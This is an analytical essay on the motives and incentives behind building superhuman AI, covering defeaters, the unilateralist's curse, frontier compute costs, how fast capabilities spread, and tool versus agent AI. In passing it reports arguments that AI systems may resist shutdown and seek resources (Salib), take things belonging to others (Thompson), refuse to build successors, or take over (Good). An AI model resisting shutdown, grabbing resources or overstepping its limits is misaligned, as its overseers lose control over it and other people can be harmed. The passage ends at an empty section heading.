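# Why build superhuman AI? The motives and incentives of companies, states and individuals

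## Why does it matter whether anyone wants to build superhuman AI?

Superhuman AI is AI that is more intelligent than any human. Most of the debate about whether it will arrive concerns technical questions, such as how much computing power it needs, whether current methods can produce it, and how many years the work will take. Much less attention goes to whether a company or government that could build it would want to.

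The best-known argument that machines will surpass human intelligence includes only half a sentence on whether anyone wants to build them. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself. That machine could then design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from AI systems designing better AI systems.

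Good wrote that the first such machine "could" design better ones, and that there "would" then be an explosion. The second claim does not follow from the first, because people never do many of the things they could do, and the same may be true of machines. Good (1962) had noticed this gap a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. His solution was for the machine to improve itself instead, for instance by becoming larger.

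### Three premises and a proviso

The philosopher David Chalmers later rewrote Good's reasoning so that the gap is in plain view. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. Superhuman AI, which Chalmers writes "AI+", is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, or "AI++", is far beyond that: at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

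1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be superhuman AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is superhuman AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these loose limits to keep the premises conservative. The key phrase is "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers deliberately keeps this definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that would prevent superintelligence, the conclusion would only be that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

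Chalmers needs the proviso because his supporting arguments show, at most, that somebody will be *able* to take each step. For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would be human-level AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. For the second premise, he argues that most ways of making human-level AI are "extendible", meaning that their makers could easily improve them to produce more intelligent AI.

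The third premise relies on a chain of AI systems. The first superhuman system, AI₁, creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on until the chain reaches superintelligence. Each system is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ, the difference in intelligence between AI₁ and its own creator, AI₀. The substantive assumption is Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Even if the thesis is entirely true, it implies only that each system is able to create the next. Each system uses this ability by definition, because Chalmers has already excluded every case in which one does not.

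So the proviso applies again at each generation. To use an invented number, if each generation independently went ahead with probability 0.9, a chain of ten would be completed only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Real generations would not be independent, though. Chalmers expects systems that value scientific progress, for example, to create successors that value it too, and an inclination to build could be passed on in the same way. One reluctant system also need not break the chain if others at the same level are willing to build.

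### What could stop the chain

Chalmers argues that an intelligence explosion requires an ability that amplifies itself, someone who uses it, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about. He names an obstacle to each.

Structural obstacles would limit how intelligent machines could become. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit of what is possible, humans might be unable to make anything more intelligent than themselves, or each gain might lead to a smaller one, with 10 per cent followed by 5 and then 2.5. (Whether returns to AI research do diminish is a separate dispute.) A correlation obstacle would arise if, for example, machines became much better at programming but no better at doing science or making peace. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, arise when the ability exists but goes unused.

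Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war that wrecks the world's industry or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are a lack of motive, or a contrary motive, that stops people or machines from building what they are able to build. One form is disinclination, in which those who could build do not want to. For example, a company might have the chips, staff and money to build a superhuman system, but its directors might decide against it because they think the result would be dangerous or cannot see who would buy it. The other form is active prevention, in which some people stop others from building, by law, money or force. An example would be a government that forbids very large training runs and sends police to a data centre whose owner ignores the ban.

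A police raid that shuts down an engineer's machines counts as a motivational defeater because it depends on other people's wish to stop her, even though she still wants to build and sees the raid as bad circumstances. The people preventing her must therefore remain willing and strong enough to do so for as long as anyone else wants to build. Chalmers thinks active prevention is entirely possible but doubts that it would succeed indefinitely.

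A machine could also do the preventing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed an "AI Nanny", a superhuman system that would detect and block further attempts at superhuman AI until people understand the risks better. Chalmers takes the idea seriously in *The Singularity: A Reply*, but argues that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time a nanny exists at one level, somebody will probably have built an ordinary system at the next level up, which would make the nanny obsolete.

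### From being able to doing

The division of defeaters follows from a general principle about action, which Chalmers states only in a footnote. The principle is that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, is sufficiently motivated to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So when an able actor does not act, either the motivation was too weak or the circumstances were unfavourable. Chalmers admits that the distinctions are not sharp, since a shortage of resources might count as unfavourable circumstances or as a lack of capacity.

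Behavioural scientists use a very similar scheme. In the COM-B model, as *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* describes it, a person, group or organisation acts when it has the capability, the opportunity and more motivation to act than to do something else. This comparison with other motives makes Chalmers's word "sufficiently" somewhat more precise. Without it, whenever an able and well-placed actor fails to build, one can blame insufficient motivation, so no outcome could disprove the principle. A company may want superhuman AI but want to avoid bankruptcy more, so a forecaster needs evidence of what actors would give up for superhuman AI as well as evidence that they want it.

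Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacles, but he also thinks it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter similarly calls disinclination "the most (but not very) likely" defeater. He adds that resisting technology or market forces is politically very difficult, though not impossible, and gives the long argument over climate change as an example.

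These are judgements, and neither Chalmers nor Hutter offers a probability or a study of how people have behaved in comparable cases. Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's paper, so his agreement on this point only weakly confirms it. Chalmers reaches his ranking largely by elimination. He finds the structural and correlation obstacles less serious than they look, which leaves the defeaters, and among those he considers human and machine choice less settled than the supply of energy. Elimination is a reasonable way to find the weakest point in an argument, but it doesn't measure how weak that point is.

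### A different decision at each step

Chalmers notes that defeaters can arise on the way to human-level AI, between human-level and superhuman AI, and between superhuman AI and superintelligence. People who speak of "the" motive to build AI tend to treat these steps as one, although different parties decide whether to take each step, and a good reason for one can be useless for the next.

Only humans decide whether to take the first step, building a machine as intelligent as a person. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, saw no point in doing so, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Barrat quotes Good's answer in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good conceded that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that at double the cost it could probably reach ultraintelligence. His answer gives a reason to take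 the first step only to people who want ultraintelligence, not to a buyer who wants a machine to do clerical work cheaply.

Such a buyer might well stop at the second step, with human-level AI already doing the work. Chalmers argues that development would continue because computing products soon become obsolete as better ones replace them. Computing does follow that pattern, but the pattern depends on motives. Computers improved year after year because customers would pay for better ones and sellers could profit by supplying them. Applying the pattern to superhuman AI assumes that customers will want machines more intelligent than themselves just as they wanted faster processors, and a customer might reasonably see a difference.

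By the third step the designers are superhuman AI systems, and Chalmers gives two reasons why they might not build successors. Their human makers could design them to be disinclined to, or they could be intelligent enough to see that successors are against their interests. The first reason means that people at step two can partly decide what happens at step three. The law professor Peter Salib develops the second at length in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the standard argument for why humans should worry about AI, which is that a highly capable system may have any goals, that most goals give it reason to seek resources and resist shutdown, and that nobody knows how to align it reliably with its maker's aims. Salib argues that all of this applies equally when the maker is a machine.

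Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector takes apart the hardware its creator runs on. Giving the second AI a copy of the first one's goal may not help, because if each earns credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal. Salib extends the worry to systems that rewrite their own code, which conflicts with Good's old remedy of letting the selfish machine improve itself.

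Salib thinks much depends on the order in which AI systems gain abilities. A system that can improve itself before it can recognise the danger may go ahead, as may one that already knows how to align its successor. Salib thinks it more likely that a system will recognise the danger while alignment is still unsolved, and predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human level if the choice is left to the machines. But while humans still own the computers and choose the training runs, a system's reluctance can slow progress only if the system is able to refuse.

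### Motives and incentives

So far "motivation" has covered both motives and incentives, which can differ. A motive is what an actor wants, and an incentive is a reward or penalty that the actor's situation attaches to a choice. An engineer's motive and incentive conflict if, for example, she wants to spend another year testing a system but her employer pays a bonus for releasing it in March.

Modern arguments about AI risk usually include a claim about incentives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a six-premise argument that AI agents will bring about an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and the second is that there will be strong incentives to do so. This improves on Good by making willingness a separate premise, but that premise attracts little debate. Thorstad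 (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, surveys ways to resist Carlsmith's argument and mentions or develops objections to every premise except this one.

Thorstad gives a reason to examine Carlsmith's second premise more closely, although he is writing about what AI agents would do and not about the people who build them. He argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would serve the agent's goals. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a laboratory director might decline to build superhuman AI even though it may bring a fortune. To conclude from Carlsmith's second premise that someone will build it, we must also assume that the incentives will outweigh whatever else the builders care about.

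Actors may also build superhuman AI while wishing that nobody would. Chalmers once discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, and they considered whether the American government might try to prevent human-level or superhuman AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention at home would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. One conversation is weak evidence of what a government will do, but the reasoning shows how an actor can fear an outcome and still find that its best move brings that outcome closer. Salib makes the general point that an arms race can produce an outcome every participant disfavours, and that this may be why humans keep improving AI despite the risks.

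A government that would prefer a world without superhuman AI is disinclined in Chalmers's sense only if it is also unwilling to build it while others might. Surveys or speeches that record the preference don't show whether the government is unwilling in this way.

Good eventually lost his reason for wanting an ultraintelligent machine but still expected people to build one. His 1965 paper had opened with a motive: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998, at 82, he wrote a short autobiography in the third person for an award from a computing society. Barrat later obtained the text from Good's assistant. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He called human beings lemmings and thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

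## How few people would it take?

Reluctance will prevent superhuman AI only if everyone who could build it is reluctant. If a hundred companies had the means and ninety-nine refused, the hundredth could still build it. So evidence that most people, most engineers or even most AI companies are reluctant does not show that nobody will build it.

The simplest form of this argument needs one formula. Suppose that n actors are able to build superhuman AI, and that each does so with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one builds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Some invented values of p show how quickly this grows:

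| Actors able to build (n) | Chance that each one builds (p) | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 5% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |

To keep the total low, each of ten actors would have to be 99 per cent certain to refrain, as in the last row.

The chance that somebody starts grows with time as well as with the number of actors, because an actor who refrains this year can decide again next year. If five actors each have a 2 per cent chance of starting in any given year, there are a hundred occasions to start over twenty years, and the chance that at least one actor does is about 87 per cent.

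### The most optimistic judge decides

The formula doesn't explain why one actor would build when the others refuse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) offers an explanation that involves no greed or malice. In its example, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that it would do more good than harm and releases them, and the temperature falls by almost a degree. All twenty may want what is best for the world, but the country with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone.

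In their model, an initiative has a true value V*, which is the same whoever undertakes it. Each of N agents wants to act only if V* is positive, but knows only its own estimate, which is V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the error, the chance that a given agent mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V*). By the formula above, the chance that at least one agent makes the mistake and acts is 1 − F(−V*)^N.

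Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so the initiative is clearly harmful. Each agent has about a 16 per cent chance of judging it worthwhile. With four agents, the chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. As the group grows, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines what happens, becomes less accurate. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth.

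One of the paper's historical cases is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have done it, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, reportedly because he thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI imperfectly. The first is that agents care only about the common good. A company that keeps the profits and shares the risks with everyone else may build even when its own estimate of V* is negative, so self-interest makes building more likely than the curse alone would. The model also assumes that it doesn't matter who acts, but a developer that trusts itself more than its rivals may value its own superhuman AI highly while dreading theirs.

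An agent who knows about the curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each agent estimate the initiative's value as if its own first estimate were the highest in the group. In one version of their model, an agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 when there are two agents and to 1 when there are four. A developer reasoning this way would treat the refusal of equally well-informed rivals as evidence that it had overlooked something. They also suggest a majority vote among those able to act, or deference to existing laws and customs. But these remedies fail if even one developer ignores them.

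One objection is that much progress came from people who acted alone against the opinion of their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that in more deferential times the curse may have offset an excess of caution. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more strongly. Who is right hardly matters for a forecast, because if superhuman AI would be good for the world, more of the actors will judge that it is, making it even more likely that one of them builds it.

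### Do the actors decide independently?

The companies that might build superhuman AI read the same research, borrow from the same lenders and hire from the same pool of engineers. Some of them also answer to the same government. Their decisions are therefore likely to be correlated, so the chance that at least one of them builds it can't be calculated as if each decided independently.

Suppose there is an even chance of an accident frightening enough to make every developer refuse to build. If it doesn't happen, each developer builds with probability 0.2. Each one's overall probability is still 0.1, as in the first row of the table, but the chance that at least one of five builds falls from 41 to 34 per cent. With a hundred developers, independent decisions would make building almost certain, but here the chance is only 50 per cent. Adding more developers can't raise it, because none of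 them builds after an accident. When there are many developers, a cause that acts on all of them at once, such as an accident or an enforced ban, can therefore prevent building where independent reluctance almost certainly would not.

A single event can also end everyone's reluctance at once. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may well have kept quiet for similar reasons. Then war broke out, and it seemed likely that Germany was working on a bomb. Rotblat confided in colleagues and so started Britain's atomic bomb project. Every physicist who had kept quiet could see the same war, so their silence offered much less protection than the same number of independent decisions would have.

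### What it takes to build at the frontier

The n in the formula counts only actors who could build superhuman AI if they chose to. Nobody knows exactly what that will require, so the best guide is what it takes to build today's leading models.

The main requirement is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs and capabilities of AI, counted five companies at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Based on the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, Epoch AI estimated that the company had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Google DeepMind may have had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according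 to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

The final training run accounts for a small part of the cost of developing a model. By July 2026, the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Epoch estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. But a developer also pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models.

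Spending has risen steeply since. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Both figures include the cost of running models for customers. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026.

A frontier AI developer needs relatively few people. Anthropic had roughly 5,000 employees when it filed to go public in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, while Google had about 32,000 when its revenue was similar. Epoch AI found in a 2024 study that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a model. Even so, widespread reluctance among engineers would not leave a developer short of staff. If a million people in the world had suitable skills and 99 per cent of them refused on principle, the remaining 10,000 could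 staff Anthropic twice over.

A willing minority would have a harder time supplying the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. A company in this position has to keep persuading customers and investors to pay for the rest.

This dependence matters because the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's agreement, the most pessimistic member can block it, much as any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. If a developer needed four irreplaceable partners and each independently agreed with probability 0.9, the project would go ahead only about 66 per cent of the time. A developer can usually replace an unwilling lender or landlord, but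 advanced chips are harder to replace, which is one reason governments use export controls on them.

Only a few people need to be willing to build superhuman AI, but few organisations are able to, which weakens the argument that someone will. With five able organisations (n = 5) and a 10 per cent chance that each builds it (p = 0.1), the formula gives a 41 per cent chance that at least one does. A forecaster who is nearly certain that someone will build it must show either that these particular companies are keen to or that many more organisations will soon be able to.

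The number of organisations able to reach any fixed level of compute is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by early 2027 and more than 200 by early 2030, though one company may train several of them. Epoch also estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend lasts, a developer that trains its first model of this size in 2029 will be far behind the leaders.

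### How long a capability stays exclusive

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scores 153.5, so OpenAI was the only company with a model at GPT-5's level for little more than three months at most. On 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. A model at GPT-5's level was therefore available to download within eight and a half months of GPT-5's release. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2.

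The scores are uncertain by several points, so the measured lag depends on how one defines catching up. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed models. The average lag was four months if the open-weight model only had to be not significantly worse than the closed one, and six months if it had to score higher. In October 2025, Epoch found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

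The true lag may be longer, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more closely to public tests and the leading companies don't always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

Government testers get similar figures for particular skills. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, judged GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight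 models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier in October 2026. An Epoch analysis from August 2025 found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

Reproducing an old capability also takes less compute than achieving it first. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and its March 2023 version scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, scores 133 and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth as many. Companies that follow the leaders also have smaller budgets. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development, and Z.ai $216 million, in the latest twelve months covered by the companies' stock-market filings. Each sum is under 5 per cent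 of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

A company with $200 million could not necessarily build superhuman AI. Followers save money partly because they know which approaches have worked for the leaders and can train on the output of the leading models. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Denain and Wu reason that a company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share was 23 per cent, against 10 per cent for OpenAI, but Z.ai's was only 12 per cent, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

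The lag therefore measures how quickly others follow a leader who keeps advancing. If the five best-resourced companies stopped tomorrow, their followers would match today's best models within months, but would then have nobody to copy and would have to pay for their own exploratory research. Restraint by the leaders could thus delay superhuman AI by much more than the current lag of four to ten months.

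### Staying out is different from refusing

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri give a reason to expect few competitors even if nobody has any scruples. They model the race for a general AI as an "all-pay contest", in which every entrant pays its costs and only the winner gets the prize. Two teams invest amounts x₁ and x₂. Team 1 wins with probability a₁x₁/(b₁ + x₁ + x₂), where a₁ is the best chance its technology could give it and b₁ measures how hard the problem is. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs Team 1 c₁. Team 2's chances and costs have the same form. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning without expecting to lose money.

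Team 1 at least breaks even as long as the two teams' total investment is at most a₁/c₁ − b₁. Naudé and Dimitri call this ceiling the team's competition coefficient. The team with the higher ceiling invests up to it, which puts the total above the weaker team's ceiling, so the weaker team stays out. For example, let b = 1 and c = 0.1 for both teams, with a = 0.5 for the stronger and 0.4 for the weaker. The ceilings are 4 and 3. The stronger team invests 4 and has a 40 per cent chance of success, while the weaker team would lose money on anything it invested. With any number of teams, only those tied for the highest ceiling take part.

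The result changes if the stronger team wants profit more than victory, because it then invests less and leaves room for the weaker one. With the same numbers, the stronger team invests 0.8 and the weaker one 2.2. A consolation prize for partial success, such as a system that falls short of the goal but still sells, raises the ceilings and so encourages investment. The real industry has many such prizes, since developers earn revenue from every model along the way. This probably helps explain why at least five companies are spending heavily, when only the strongest would invest in the strict winner-takes-all version.

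Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competing teams is unlikely ever to be very large, which they find somewhat reassuring. But their model also implies that the weaker team is willing to build and stays out only because the stronger one is investing so much. If the stronger team withdraws, the weaker team's best response is to invest 3. The number of organisations now at the frontier may therefore understate how many would work there if it were less crowded. This is another way in which actors' decisions are not independent, and it makes it more likely that someone will build, because one actor's refusal improves the prospects of the next.

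### The first builder and later ones

Chalmers considers a version of the argument in which machines do the building. Even if nearly every superhuman AI were disinclined to create successors, a single one that greatly valued creating them might be enough to continue the chain to superintelligence. He grants that this may be right if that system is the first superhuman AI. If it comes later, other superhuman systems may already be able to control it and could stop the chain from continuing.

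His reply applies to human builders too, because one willing actor is enough only if nobody stops it. Suppose that ten actors each independently have a 10 per cent chance of trying to build superhuman AI. If nobody stops them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If others independently stop each attempt with a probability of 90 per cent, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. Only other people can resist the first organisation to attempt superhuman AI. Later ones may also face whoever succeeded first, who would have a superhuman system to help detect and obstruct them.

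Once someone has built superhuman AI, others will very likely build it too unless someone stops them. At present rates of diffusion, one company's new capability reaches its closest rivals in a few months and the public within about a year. If superhuman AI spread in the same way, so many actors would soon be able to build it that the formula would give a probability near 1 even for a low p. General reluctance would then make almost no difference, and anyone who wanted to limit superhuman AI to its first builder would have to actively prevent others from building it.

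For now, the candidates to build superhuman AI first are about five American companies, a second tier of mostly Chinese ones, and any government prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars. Because there are so few of them and their decisions influence one another, multiplying probabilities cannot show that one of them will go ahead. Whether one does depends on what these particular companies and governments stand to gain.

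## Why would companies want general-purpose agents and not only narrow tools?

A company automates a job when a machine can do it for less than the company pays people to do it. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $20,000, switching saves the company $40,000 a year. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) add in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that machines can often work faster, for longer and with fewer errors, so a machine may be worth buying even when it costs as much as the person.

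This explains why companies want machines for particular jobs, but not why they would want a general-purpose agent, an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and across many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. Most successful machines are narrow, and buyers are content with a dishwasher that only washes dishes.

### Spreading the cost of development

One reason companies would want general-purpose agents is engineering cost. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, a narrow AI system often needs major changes or a complete redesign before it can take on a new task. A system that could learn many tasks with little re-engineering would spread its development cost over all of them.

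Suppose that a narrow system does one job and costs $8 million to develop, while a general system costs $50 million to develop plus $1 million to adapt to each job. Suppose also, for now, that both cost the same to run. These figures are invented.

| Jobs to automate | One narrow system for each job | One general system |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $24 million | $53 million |
| 7 | $56 million | $57 million |
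| 8 | $64 million | $58 million |
| 10 | $80 million | $60 million |
| 50 | $400 million | $100 million |

For ten jobs, the general system saves $20 million. If N is the cost of a narrow system, G the cost of developing the general one and a the cost of adapting it to each job, the general system is cheaper once the number of jobs exceeds G/(N − a). Here G/(N − a) is 50/7, or just over seven, so the general system is cheaper for eight or more jobs.

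The result depends on running costs. If the general system costs $500,000 a year more to run on each job, and each job lasts four years, the two options cost the same at ten jobs. A bank that needs to do one task a billion times, such as reading the numbers on cheques, should probably still buy a narrow system.

The general system has a larger advantage in small jobs. Suppose a company has forty such jobs, and automating each would save $3 million in wages. A narrow system for each job would cost $8 million, so the company wouldn't build one. But if it already has the general system, it can adapt it to each job for $1 million, gaining $2 million per job and $80 million in all. Many offices have dozens of jobs like these, each done by two or three people and too small to have justified its own software project.

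Developers have an even stronger reason than their customers to prefer general-purpose agents. Selling a tool for a single clerical job could not cover the billions of dollars a year a leading developer spends on compute for research, so the developer has to sell the same model for programming, legal research, customer service and any other use buyers find.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that automation increases the demand for generality. Companies automate routine tasks first. The remaining tasks require adaptability that narrow systems lack, and they make up a growing part of the economy. For example, an insurer might spend $80 million a year on routine claims and $20 million on unusual ones. If software handles the routine claims for $8 million, the unusual ones rise from 20 to 71 per cent of the total cost.

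The insurer's managers will notice the unusual claims more, but automating them would still save at most $20 million, so the incentive has grown only relative to the insurer's other costs. The incentive grows in absolute terms if cheaper claims handling lets the insurer sell more policies. With three times as many customers, the unusual claims would cost $60 million a year. The argument therefore works best in industries where lower prices bring in many more buyers.

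### Why instructions run out

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) explains why it is often too expensive for a company to rely on software that follows detailed instructions. Somebody has to work out the best way to do the task, foresee every situation that might arise and write down what to do in each. A task with only twenty yes-or-no complications (the flight is full or it isn't, the traveller has a visa or doesn't) has over a million possible combinations. Buyers avoid this work by paying for a system that can work out for itself how to reach the goal.

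Thompson compares the buyer to a lawyer whose car is making an odd noise. The lawyer could study engines and tell the mechanic exactly which parts to replace, but saying "please fix it" is easier.

The mechanic in the analogy is a specialist. The lawyer wants someone who can solve unfamiliar problems with cars, and doesn't care whether the same person can also do tax returns. Thompson's argument therefore shows why buyers want judgement within a job, but the cost argument is needed to explain why one system should have judgement in many jobs.

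Letting an agent use its own judgement also carries risks. Most people who tell a mechanic to fix a noise expect a phone call before he replaces the engine. In Thompson's example, an AI told to clean a factory has reason to gather supplies, and it may take things that belong to other people. Thompson adds that companies might train systems to acquire resources, because this makes the systems better at valuable work. Buyers therefore have reasons both to grant an agent freedom and to limit it, and the best amount depends on how much harm its mistakes can do.

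### Could a collection of services do the same work?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argues that companies could have all the benefits of general AI without building a general agent. Buyers value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and none of these services needs every ability. A collection of services, each limited to its task, could cover every task if one of them developed new services. Drexler calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services".

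A retailer that wants to open a warehouse in Poland could use one service to compare sites, another to draft the lease, and a third to check the draft against Polish law. If the retailer also needs a local flood forecast and no existing service provides it, a development service builds one that does. Another service coordinates the rest, so the retailer deals with a single interface. None of these services pursues the retailer's interests in general or keeps working on plans of its own after the warehouse opens.

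Drexler disputes what he sees as the two reasons people expect somebody to build an AI agent that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the wider world: that self-improving AI will almost unavoidably become such an agent, or that the agent would be too valuable to resist. He argues that researchers can automate AI development with ordinary specialised tools, none of which has to modify itself. Once those tools can provide any service on request, he says, a self-modifying agent would offer no additional services.

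A careful company would also value services because engineers can test each component separately, reuse the ones that work and have independent systems check each other's output for faults. This is harder with a single opaque agent that contains both the product and the process that improves it.

Drexler still thinks somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of it and comprehensive services would make it easier. He also expects the services themselves to become superintelligent, so a company that took his advice would still buy superhuman AI, but as separate services. His argument is therefore relevant to what form superhuman AI takes and how dangerous it is, but it gives very little reason to think companies won't want it.

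The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, more restrictive than Drexler's, that an AI give advice and people carry it out. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. Gwern objects that people want to be at their destination without having to drive, rather than to get good advice about a route.

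The economic part of the reply rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a project needs 90 hours of analysis and 10 hours of human review, an AI that cuts the analysis to one hour shortens the project from 100 hours to 11, making it about nine times faster. Further improvements in the AI can't make the project more than ten times faster while the review still takes ten hours, so the only large gain left comes from removing the reviewers.

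In chess, the human's role in human-computer teams shrank over time. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for automation, though, because the rules are fixed and a lost game harms nobody.

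Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can run experiments, choose which data to learn from and decide how long to think about a problem. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent never does worse than a tool. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it does equally well where action is useless and better elsewhere. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. An agent that hasn't can do damage that a tool could not, and buyers will weigh that damage against the gain. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to persist.

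Most of this is compatible with Drexler's position, since the AI services he describes can include agents. A program that trades shares in microseconds without human involvement is an agent, but a narrow one. Gwern shows why companies want systems that act, while Drexler asks whether one system needs to combine many abilities with open-ended goals.

### The agents of 2026

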